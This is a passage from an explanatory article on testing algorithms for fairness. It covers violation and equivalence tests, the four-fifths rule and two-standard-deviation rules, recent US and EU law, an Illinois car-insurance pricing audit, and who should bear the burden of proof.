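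3.84 − 1.28 × 1.04 ≈ 2.51

The multiplier is 1.28 instead of 1.645 because the confidence level is 90%. Allowing for error in both rates raises the standard error to 1.98 points and lowers the bound to about 1.3.

| | 90% lower bound | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| White rate treated as known | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Both rates estimated | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

A violation of the 1-point tolerance is still detected at the 90% confidence level but not at the 95% level, whereas Tang and colleagues certify it at both. If the true gap were exactly equal to the tolerance, their calculation would raise a false alarm about 25% of the time, although the stated rate is 10%.

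In the new paper, Tang and colleagues state that the method requires the error in the target to be negligible next to the ordinary sampling error, but they use a target that doesn't meet this condition. They also describe their bound as stronger than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès obtained from a bootstrap in 2024, but a higher lower bound is an improvement only if its error rate is no higher than stated.

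For deficits, the null hypothesis is that the gap lies between −ε and 0. Tang and colleagues compared groups of women with all defendants rated high-risk. The largest shortfall was among White women under 25, for whom the rating came true at least 15.4 points less often, at a confidence level of 90%. The confidence level applies to each bound separately, without adjusting for the number of groups they examined.

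### Four-fifths and two standard deviations

The choice of tolerance needs a justification, because with enough data, a disparity of 5.01 points fails a 5-point tolerance and one of 4.99 passes. The best-known candidate from law is the four-fifths rule, which four US agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines set out when an employer must show that a hiring test is valid. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

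Raghavan and Kim show that the agencies called the figure a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. It did not come from a theory of how much inequality is acceptable. The guidelines exclude its use for deciding individual complaints. They also allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruitment has changed the applicant pool.

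The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to one fifth of group A's approval rate, so the allowed gap shrinks as that rate falls. Group B's rate can be 12 percentage points lower when group A's is 60%, but only 0.8 points lower when group A's is 4%.

Courts have more often relied on a rule about evidence. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican-American. Of 870 people summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican-American; random selection would have produced about 688. The standard deviation was about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

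In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court applied the same measure to employment. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The outcome depended on the labour market used for comparison. In St. Louis County without the city of St. Louis, 5.7% of teachers were Black. At that rate, about 23 of the hires would be expected to be Black, and the actual number was 1.7 standard deviations lower. With the city included, the share was 15.4%, which raises the expected number to about 62 and the shortfall to 6.5 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide which comparison was right.

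Two standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of about 0.046 and three to about 0.003. The rule is a significance level for a null hypothesis of zero, so it sets no limit on the size of an acceptable disparity. The four-fifths rule sets a limit on size and ignores sampling error. They can easily conflict:

| | Selection rates | People per group | Ratio | Standard deviations from zero |
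|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, small record | 60% and 54% | 500 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Lender, large record | 60% and 54% | 5,000 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| Larger firm | 30% and 20% | 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Smaller firm | 30% and 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule on both records, but its gap on the larger record is far more than three standard deviations. In Raghavan and Kim's example, both firms fail the four-fifths rule. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. Raghavan and Kim use the larger firm to illustrate a more meaningful disparity, but even its gap is less than two standard deviations.

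A violation test can combine the two rules by taking its tolerance from one and its standard of evidence from the other. The null hypothesis is that group B's rate is at least 80% of group A's, and the statistic is

z = (0.8 p_A − p_B)/√(0.64 s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where p_A and p_B are the selection rates and the other symbols are as before. For the larger firm z is 0.74, well short of 1.645. With the same selection rates, it would need about 500 men and 500 women before the data established that its true ratio was below four-fifths. The lender would pass on either record.

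Courts have not adopted this test or any fixed formula. Raghavan and Kim report that courts can find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and reject the claim when it is below, and that judges weigh the size of a disparity together with its statistical significance. Even a clear disparity does not decide the case, because the employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the job.

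### Newer thresholds in New York and Colorado

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For tools that give scores, the share of each group scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test or confidence interval, so readers tend to apply the familiar 0.8 threshold themselves.

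Comparing each group with the most selected group is risky when groups are small, because the highest observed rate is partly due to luck. If eight groups of 50 applicants each had a true selection rate of 60%, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 72% of the highest.

In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a numerical tolerance in a draft rule on life insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. Insurers would have to investigate further if the approval rate for a racial group differed from the rate for White applicants by a statistically significant amount and by at least 5 percentage points. The draft had a similar 5% threshold for premiums.

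This double condition is weaker than a test with a 5-point tolerance, because the significance test compares the gap with zero and the 5 points apply only to the observed gap. The lender with 5,000 applicants per group meets both conditions, though its record does not establish a disparity above 5 points. With large samples, an insurer whose true disparity is exactly 5 points would trigger the rule about half the time. The rule may be sensible if it leads only to further testing, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

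### From four-fifths to five-fourths

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, carried the four-fifths rule over to a different kind of fairness. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. The auditor first needs a measure of distance between people that ignores differences linked to the sensitive attribute, so that two applicants who differ only in such ways count as identical. The test then does the following for each person in the audit data:

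1. It records the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that person's true outcome.
2. It alters the person's record in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, with a penalty for moving away from the original under the chosen distance.
3. After a fixed number of steps, it divides the new loss by the old one.

A ratio of 1 means the search found no similar person for whom the model does worse. The null hypothesis is that the average ratio is at most 1.25, and the test rejects when

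average ratio − 1.645 × standard error > 1.25

This has the same structure as the lender's test, with the cut-off set at the boundary. Maity and colleagues got the 1.25 by inverting 4/5. They reasoned that if a group's selection rate may be no less than four-fifths of another's, then a person's loss should rise to no more than five-fourths of its original value.

The analogy is loose. A selection rate is the share of people who get something they want, whereas a loss is a mathematical penalty, often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. With that loss, a 25% increase lowers a probability of 90% to about 88%, but a probability of 50% to 42%. The limit also applies to the average ratio, although the reasoning behind it is about individuals. If 95% of people had a ratio of 1 and the other 5% had a ratio of 5, the average would be 1.20 and the model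 would be within the tolerance. Maity and colleagues say that the right value depends on the application, and they suggest a stricter one for auditors who want stronger guarantees.

They tested four models that used US census data, excluding race and gender, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They repeated the experiment 10 times. In the table, the lower bound is the quantity that the test compares with 1.25, averaged over the repetitions.

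| Model | Lower bound on the ratio | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

The third model had almost no gap between men and women in its error rates, but it did worse than the ordinary network on the individual test. Maity and colleagues suspect that methods for balancing groups sometimes do so by treating similar people differently. The fourth model's result came with the lowest accuracy, 76.5% compared with 81.7% for the ordinary network (both averaged over the two income classes).

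Three of the models would have received the same verdict at a tolerance of 1.1 or 1.5, so the loose analogy made little difference here. The length of the search matters more, because a short search finds few bad cases. The unfair models failed only after enough steps, and Maity and colleagues used 500. A tolerance of 1.25 therefore has a definite meaning only once the auditor has set the number of steps. The search also requires access to the model's internal gradients, which an outside auditor rarely has.

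### The case against fixed numbers, and for them

Software developers have gone further than the courts in treating 0.8 as a rule. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how popular fairness toolkits implemented the ratio without its legal context. Raghavan and Kim argue that developers are mistaken if they think a ratio above 0.8 satisfies the law. They also object that the ratio is a crude measure, because the gap it allows depends heavily on how selective the process is.

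They worry more about incentives, because a developer can use as a target the same ratio that a court uses to review what a practice did. Vendors often run parity tests on a new model, remove the inputs that contribute to a significant difference, rebuild it and repeat until the model passes. An employer may also choose the cut-off at which two groups have equal selection rates, even though the ranking favours one group at every other cut-off. The equal rates mean little if people later in the process rely on the ranking.

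Rebuilding until a model passes also raises the chance that a model with a real disparity gets through. The zero-gap test on 500 applicants per group detects a disparity of 6 points 48% of the time. If a vendor tested three models that all had this disparity, each on a fresh sample, there would be an 89% chance that at least one passed.

Fixed numbers have advantages. An employer can work out in advance whether it will attract attention, and two auditors with the same record will agree. An agency with thousands of employers to watch can't debate how much inequality is acceptable for each one. A published number also keeps the auditor from choosing a tolerance after seeing which one gives the desired verdict. The agencies wanted some of these advantages in 1978 because they had been giving employers inconsistent guidance on hiring tests.

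Much of the criticism is about how people apply the 0.8 threshold. If an auditor treats 0.8 as a tolerance and tests whether the true ratio is below it, a firm with 10 male and 10 female applicants no longer fails because of a single hire, and a trivial gap in a huge record no longer counts. Two problems remain: one ratio can't suit both a job with a 2% hiring rate and one with a 90% rate, and people are still tempted to aim at any known target. An agency could address the first problem by setting a tolerance for each kind of decision, which it could justify by counting the people affected. If a lender receives 100,000 applications a year from group B, a tolerance of 5 percentage points allows up to 5,000 more refusals than parity with group A would produce. Regulators and lenders can debate whether that is acceptable without knowing statistics. Addressing the second problem requires checking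 the model itself and whether its predictions are accurate for each group, because a better tolerance doesn't prevent gaming.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The US federal government is abandoning the policy that produced the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". This liability holds organisations responsible for unequal effects without proof of intent. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) criticises the department for overturning more than 50 years of law without taking public comment.

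On 9 June 2026 the department turned to employment, with an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concerns the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and it declares the commission's guidelines unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines. The office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. Raghavan and Kim also worry that employers will aim for a passing statistic, but they want regulators to use better tests.

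The office interprets the law to mean that a disparity matters only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An auditor could therefore find a disparity far beyond any tolerance without showing that the employer violated the law as the office interprets it.

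The Justice Department describes the opinion as part of carrying out the president's order. The opinion did not repeal the guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged were still in effect. The federal government's personnel office has since removed them from its regulations, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines.

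Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion leaves the statute unchanged and does not end claims by private parties or under state law. Employers still have a reason to measure disparities, even as federal enforcers lose interest in them.

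The EU's equality directives prohibit a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" unless it is objectively justified. EU law has never had a four-fifths rule, and the directives leave courts to decide how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a gap of 8.5 points and a ratio of 0.89. The Court did not think these figures showed, on their face, that a considerably smaller share of women could meet the condition. It added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period, and that national courts should check whether the figures cover enough people and reflect more than chance.

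The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable disparity, so a provider that tests for disparities has to choose a tolerance and defend it.

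## Testing whether a gap is small enough

A firm that has set a tolerance will usually want to show that its system stays within it. The tests described so far can't show that, because a system can pass them simply because there is too little data. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the long run. With 50 applicants from each group, a test for a gap of zero would miss this 20-point disparity nearly half the time. It would miss a 6-point disparity about 91% of the time.

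Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect, as Lakens warns in *Equivalence Tests* (2017). *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in assessments of medical AI.

The error also gives firms a reason to collect less data. In *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022) studied computerised tests for learning disabilities in Israeli higher education. If developers find that such a test works differently for men and women, they may have to build and maintain two models. Under ordinary significance testing, they can make that finding less likely by using a smaller sample or measuring less precisely.

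### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test starts from the opposite presumption. Its null hypothesis is that the disparity is at or beyond the tolerance, in either direction:

|disparity| ≥ ε

The null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as a chosen tolerance ε, so rejecting it supports the claim that the disparity is smaller than ε. Donald Schuirmann described the standard procedure in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer may have to show that two versions of a medicine behave alike in the body, and failing to find a difference between them isn't enough to show that.

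The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If a positive gap means that group B does worse, the conditions are:

- to rule out a disparity of ε or more against group B: (observed gap − ε)/standard error < −1.645
- to rule out a disparity of ε or more against group A: (observed gap + ε)/standard error > 1.645

The lender passes only if it passes both tests. Running two tests does not double the risk of a wrong pass, because the true disparity can't be at both ends of the band. If the true disparity is 5 points against group B, a wrong pass requires an error in the test for group B, which happens at most 5% of the time.

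The two conditions hold when the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below ε and the observed gap minus 1.645 standard errors is above −ε. This means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −ε and ε. The level is 90% instead of 95% because the interval leaves out 5% on each side, which matches the 5% level of each test.

For the lender with 5,000 applicants per group, the interval is

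6 ± 1.645 × 0.99, or about 4.4 to 7.6 points

With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender doesn't pass, because its disparity could be as large as 7.6 points. The violation test showed that the same data don't establish a violation either.

At this sample size, the lender would need an observed gap below about 3.4 points to pass. With a gap of 3 points, the interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6. A test of whether the gap is zero would reject fairness on the same data, with a p-value of about 0.002. The two results are compatible because the disparity is very probably real and small enough to be acceptable.

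With 500 applicants per group, the interval extends 5.1 points on either side of the observed gap. Even a lender whose record showed identical approval rates would get an interval from −5.1 to 5.1 and not pass, so a small sample no longer helps the lender.

### Three verdicts

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build an audit protocol around the position of this interval. The auditor fixes the criterion, the tolerance and the method before looking at the data, then gives one of three verdicts:

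- **Pass:** the whole interval is inside the tolerance band.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses an edge of the band.

These are the chances of each verdict for lenders with 5,000 applicants per group and a tolerance of 5 points:

| True disparity | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
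| 3 points | 65% | 35% | 0.01% |
| 4 points | 26% | 73% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 6 points | 0.4% | 73% | 26% |
| 8 points | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

Because the protocol limits both kinds of error at once, it gives no answer for a wide band of lenders. More data narrows that band but never removes it, since a lender with a gap of exactly 5 points will get no answer 90% of the time, however large its record.

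If a test has no separate verdict for samples that are too small, readers can mistake an inconclusive result for a finding of unfairness. A certification scheme in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points. One model trained on photographs of faces had an observed gap of 1.2 points, and a deliberately biased version had a gap of 9.3. The results table marks both "Failed", and only a footnote symbol indicates that the first model's sample was too small.

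Insufficient information should lead to more data, according to Huang and Hooker, or to some other step that the auditor has specified beforehand. (An auditor who keeps adding data and rechecking until the interval clears the band needs the methods for sequential audits, because repeated checks raise the error rate.)

Passing the test also means little if the tolerance is too loose. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio of the detection rates is exactly four-fifths. Watson and colleagues use the four-fifths margin in their own calculations but say that a difference this large would probably be unacceptable. If doctors would tolerate at most five extra missed cancers per 100, the ratio must be at least about 0.95. Watson and colleagues also recommend publishing the interval, for the same reason that a violation test should be reported with its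 lower bound. A 90% interval of 0.98 to 1.04 gives readers much more information than the fact that the ratio met a lower limit of 0.80.

### Car insurance in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried their protocol on car insurance prices that ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports had collected for an investigation in 2017. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes the data. A commercial supplier provided quotes for a fictional driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Illinois's insurance regulator provided the amounts insurers paid on liability claims in each zip code from 2012 to 2014.

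The audit covers 34 insurers and 923 zip codes. In 104 of these zip codes, at least half the residents are not white. The average yearly premium for liability cover was $482 there and $356 in the other zip codes, a difference of 35.5%. Average claims per insured car were only 11.6% higher.

To allow for risk, Huang and Hooker fitted a regression for each insurer:

log(premium) = constant + β × minority + γ × log(risk) + ψ × Chicago + residual

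Here "minority" is 1 for the 104 zip codes and 0 for the rest, "risk" is the average claims cost, and "Chicago" is 1 for zip codes in the city. The coefficient β measures the premium gap between minority and white areas with the same claims cost. Because premiums are on a log scale, a β of 0.10 means that premiums are about 10.5% higher in minority areas. This is a test of conditional parity, which compares groups that are alike in the factors the auditor accepts as legitimate.

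### Standard errors when the price is fixed

To put an interval around β, the auditor needs its standard error, and Huang and Hooker argue that the usual formula is wrong for pricing algorithms. In an ordinary regression, analysts treat the residuals as random noise with the same variance everywhere. An insurer's prices contain no such noise, because the same driver at the same address will get the same quote twice unless the insurer has updated its system. Each residual is the difference between the insurer's actual pricing formula, with its territories and tiers, and the auditor's much simpler equation.

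The estimate of β is still uncertain, because another selection of zip codes would have given another value. But the size of the residuals may depend on the kind of zip code, and the usual formula ignores this. If x_i lists the characteristics of zip code i, X is the table of all those lists, and r_i is the residual, the two formulas for the variance of the coefficients are

usual: s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where s² is the average squared residual

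corrected: (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ r_i² x_i x_iᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Statisticians call the corrected version a sandwich estimator, because the middle term sits between two copies of the same matrix. It pairs each residual with the zip code it came from. Huang and Hooker use a variant called HC3, which enlarges the residuals of zip codes with unusual characteristics. These zip codes pull the fitted equation towards themselves, which makes their residuals too small.

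A simpler case shows why the usual formula can err in either direction. Suppose the auditor just compares average premiums in the 104 minority and 819 white zip codes. If premiums have a standard deviation of $60 in the minority areas and $30 in the white ones, the usual formula gives a standard error of $3.60, but the correct figure is $6.00. The usual formula applies the smaller spread of the many white areas to the few minority areas, which contribute most of the uncertainty. If the standard deviations are swapped, the usual formula gives $6.00 and the correct figure is $3.60.

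Across the 34 insurers, the corrected standard error was between 0.685 and 1.775 times the usual one, with an average ratio of 1.065. For 14 insurers, the difference was more than 15%. No single safety factor would fix the usual formula, because it overstated the standard error for some insurers and understated it for others.

Huang and Hooker call the usual formula "structurally invalid", which somewhat overstates their result, since they show that it works when the size of the residuals is unrelated to the characteristics in the regression. The best-known form of the sandwich estimator dates from 1980, and most statistical software offers it. Huang and Hooker add an explanation of why an auditor of a fixed algorithm should use it by default. The estimator still treats zip codes as independent draws, but insurers often price neighbouring zip codes as one territory, so the true uncertainty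 is probably larger than it estimates.

### Every insurer fails

To pass, an insurer had to meet two conditions. Its interval for β had to lie within the four-fifths band, which on the log scale runs from −0.223 to 0.223, and its gap in dollars had to be within 5% of the average premium of $370, or $18.51. Both margins came from existing rules and proposals. All 34 insurers failed. The gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or from 9% to 43%:

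| Insurer | Gap per year | Published interval for β | With the 5% margin | With the four-fifths band alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 0.315 to 0.397 | Fail | Fail |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 0.205 to 0.238 | Fail | Insufficient information |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 0.079 to 0.102 | Fail | Pass |
| Garrison | $34 | 0.074 to 0.100 | Fail | Pass |

Garrison's interval is well inside the four-fifths band, and Garrison fails only because of the 5% margin. Any insurer that met the 5% margin, which is about 0.049 on the log scale, would also meet the four-fifths condition, so that condition did not affect any verdict.

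The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of margin. Under the four-fifths band alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would pass, nine would fail and eight would be classed as having insufficient information. In Huang and Hooker's full results, eight intervals contain the upper limit of 0.223 and nine lie entirely above it, which contradicts their statement that no interval comes near that limit.

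The intervals that Huang and Hooker describe as 90% intervals are also actually 80% intervals, because they extend only 1.28 standard errors on either side. Garrison's 90% interval would run from about 0.071 to 0.103. These corrections don't change any verdict under either margin, because the insurers' gaps are large by comparison. As Huang and Hooker acknowledge, the gaps are also large enough that an ordinary test for a gap of zero would have flagged all 34 insurers, so the equivalence test adds no detections on this dataset. It would matter more for an insurer with a gap of 2% or 3%, which an ordinary test might flag and an equivalence test might clear.

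The 34 verdicts are also not independent, because the insurers belong to 15 corporate groups and sister companies often have nearly the same prices. Two State Farm companies, for instance, have identical results.

### The proxy test

In their other test, Huang and Hooker check whether a pricing factor works as a proxy for race. They fit the regression without the minority variable, then add it and see how much the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes, from φ to φ′. A large shift, φ − φ′, suggests that the factor had been acting as a proxy for race. The only factor they could test was the claims cost itself.

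The result depends heavily on how the auditor calculates the uncertainty of the shift. The variance of a difference is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice leaves out the last term, the covariance, as if the two coefficients came from separate samples. But both regressions use the same prices in the same zip codes, so any peculiarity of the sample moves both coefficients together and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Including the covariance reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. For Metropolitan Property & Casualty, it fell from 0.0245 to 0.0021, and the test statistic rose from 1.34 to 15.73.

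Without the covariance, none of the 34 shifts was significant. With it, all 34 were. Huang and Hooker also required the coefficient to change by at least 10%, to avoid flagging trivial shifts, and 16 insurers exceeded that threshold. (The text gives the number as 17 in two places, but the tables list 16.)

This looks like a second body of evidence against the insurers, but it is mostly the first one again. By a standard identity of linear regression,

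φ − φ′ = β × d

where d measures how strongly the minority variable rises with claims cost once the regression allows for the other factors. Because d depends only on the zip codes, it is the same for every insurer, and the published figures put it at about 0.09. Each insurer's shift is therefore its conditional gap multiplied by the same constant. Once all 34 had a clear conditional gap, all 34 were bound to have a shift.

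The identity also suggests that the new test statistics are too large. For Farmers Automobile, the conditional gap is about 7 standard errors from zero. The shift is this gap multiplied by an estimated constant, which should normally make it less certain, yet the published shift is 12.6 standard errors from zero. This is probably because the formula for the shift uses the whole premium, whereas the corrected formula for β uses only the residual. Leaving out the covariance was a mistake, but the size of the correction is less certain than the jump from 0 to 34 implies.

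The 10% threshold can also flag one insurer and pass another with a larger gap between minority and white areas, if the second insurer's prices depend more on risk. USAA Casualty charges about 9.5% more in minority areas and is flagged, while State Farm Mutual charges about 25% more and isn't. This happens because the threshold compares the shift with the original coefficient, and State Farm's premiums respond nearly four times as strongly to claims cost as USAA Casualty's.

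### What the insurers said

Lynch (2017), chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, disputed the original investigation in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*. He objected that ProPublica had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in a zip code. Suppose people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. Everyone in one zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge a high-mileage driver $200 in either place is treating her equally. But her premium equals the average loss in the first zip code and is twice the average loss in the minority one, which looks like overcharging.

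In a reply reposted by The Beachwood Reporter, ProPublica and Consumer Reports said they had compared average premiums in minority areas with those in whiter areas with similar accident costs. That answers Lynch's example, because the investigation would not have compared his two zip codes, which have different costs. Huang and Hooker's regression makes a similar adjustment.

A modified version of the objection still holds. Suppose two areas both have average losses of $150. In the white area people drive 10,000 miles at a cost of 1.5 cents a mile, and in the minority area they drive 5,000 miles on more dangerous roads at 3 cents a mile. The fictional teacher drives about 13,000 miles a year wherever she lives. She would cost $195 to insure in the white area and $390 in the minority area, so an accurate insurer would charge her twice as much in the minority area even though average losses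 are equal. ProPublica found similar results for 44 driver profiles, but these don't answer the objection, because each result still compares a fixed driver's premium with the losses of whoever lives in the area.

Lynch also pointed out that drivers buy different amounts of cover. The Illinois figures are based on actual payouts, so if people in minority areas tend to buy cheaper policies with lower limits, the figures understate the cost of insuring the teacher there.

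Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap such differences explain, because insurers rarely publish their own losses. ProPublica found one exception, a filing by Nationwide in California. The disparity for a Nationwide subsidiary was 14% when measured against the state's loss figures and 21% against the company's own. The gap was larger with the better data, but one insurer in another state is weak evidence for the Illinois results.

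Huang and Hooker present the audit as an illustration, not a judgement on any insurer. They also note that the data describe neighbourhoods instead of individual customers, the claims are several years older than the prices, and the regression adjusts for only two factors besides race. "Fail" here means that minority areas pay at least 5% more than white areas after adjusting for average claims cost and for Chicago. A regulator with each insurer's own loss data could run the same test and learn much more.

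### Who should have to prove what

Choosing a null hypothesis also means choosing who suffers when there is little data. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) distinguish the optimist's model, which presumes that a system is fair, as a court presumes innocence, from the pessimist's model, which presumes that it is unfair.

They apply this to a minimum standard instead of a gap. Every group must get a performance of at least c, which might be an accuracy of 65%. If m is the observed accuracy in a group of n people, the rules are:

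- optimist: accept c if m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) ≥ c for every group
- pessimist: accept c only if m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) ≥ c for every group

Suppose the worst-served group has an observed accuracy of 70%. With 50 people in the group, the optimist would accept that it meets a standard as high as 81%, and the pessimist only 59%. With 5,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the figures are 71% and 69%.

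A firm that wants a good rating therefore has opposite incentives under the two models. Under the optimist's model, testing more people lowers its score from 81% to 71%, so the firm does better to "look the other way", as Himmelreich and colleagues put it. Under the pessimist's model, testing more people raises its score from 59% to 69%.

They checked whether the bad incentive appears in practice by training models on growing shares of standard fairness datasets. The optimist's score mostly rose with more data, which they found reassuring. But the extra data also went into training, and models trained on more data tend to be more accurate. A firm that has already finished its model and only has to decide how thoroughly to test it would get no such benefit, so it would still have an incentive to test less thoroughly.

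This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the firm. Huang and Hooker add that the firm controls the system and usually the records, so it can produce evidence that a regulator or a rejected applicant can't. They also argue that equivalence tests benefit honest firms. Under the zero-gap test, the best result a fair firm can get is that no unfairness was found, and with enough data the test will flag even a negligible gap. An equivalence test lets the firm show that its gap is small enough, and more data makes this easier.

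The case for the optimist is that a finding of unfairness may lead to fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation for a firm, and that most legal systems expect accusers to prove such charges. US disparate-impact cases, as Watkins and Chen explain, start with statistical evidence of a disparity, before anyone considers the employer's defences. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin's *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) lists control over the probability of wrongly calling a model unfair among the advantages of its tests.

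The pessimist's model can be expensive for honest firms. With a tolerance of 5 points and approval rates near 57%, a lender needs these numbers of applicants to have an 80% chance of passing:

| True disparity | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 7,600 |
| 4 points | 30,000 |

All of these lenders are acceptable. A national bank can supply 7,600 applicants per group, but a small credit union may not see that many in a decade. If lenders had to pass the test before using an algorithm, the rule would favour large ones regardless of how fairly each one lends.

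How hard it is to collect enough data depends on the kind of evidence. An insurer can generate thousands of quotes for fictional drivers in an afternoon, but a hospital has to wait for patients to fall ill. Watson and colleagues calculated how many patients are needed to show that a model detects a disease equally well in two groups, with a four-fifths margin and an 80% chance of passing. They assumed that the model detects 75% of cases in both groups and that a quarter of the patients belong to the disadvantaged group. The test needs about 1,200 patients if a quarter of all patients have the disease, and about 30,700 if 1% have it.

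Small groups do badly under both models. The lender can't pass until group B has about 270 applicants, however many there are in group A. Watson and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a genetic mutation in lung tumours. Only about 90 of the 1,465 patients had Asian ancestry, and perhaps 22 of those had the mutation. Even if the model detected the mutation equally well in patients of Asian and European ancestry, the study would have had little chance of showing this. A firm that had to prove fairness for every small group might merge groups until they were large enough to test, which could hide differences between them, or it might stop offering the product to people it couldn't test. Under the optimist's model, the firm would pass, and the small group would be protected only against a very large disparity.

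Putting the burden on firms also lets them decide when to test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that firms can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. Suppose a pass is worth $1 million to a lender, an audit costs $20,000, and the lender knows that its disparity is exactly at the tolerance. Its 5% chance of wrongly passing is worth $50,000 on average, so it can expect to profit from the audit. The paper proposes a contract that ties the firm's reward to the strength of its evidence, so that firms lose money on average by submitting products that don't deserve approval. A regulator could also require firms to register every audit in advance, which would stop them from hiding failed audits.

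Relaxing the standard of proof may help honest firms less than expected. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models firms that choose how much evidence to collect, and finds that a higher significance level can make a firm less likely to pass, because an easier test may lead it to collect less data.

Huang and Hooker's protocol combines the optimist's and the pessimist's models by requiring proof of fairness for a pass and proof of a violation for a fail. The third verdict is insufficient information, and the burden depends on what happens after it. A lender that may carry on as before has little reason to gather more data, but making lenders stop would hurt small lenders and those with few applicants from group B most. A regulator could fine only lenders that fail, let only those that pass claim publicly to be fair, and let the rest continue for a fixed period while they collect the missing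 records. It would still have to decide what to do about lenders that could never collect enough.

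## Trading missed unfairness against false alarms

An auditor who worries about missing unfair lenders can lower the tolerance, raise the significance level or collect more data. The tolerance, ε, sets what counts as unfair, and the significance level, α, sets how often the auditor will accept a false alarm. Once both are fixed, the sample size determines how many violations the test misses. People often confuse the three changes because each makes a violation test flag more lenders with large disparities.

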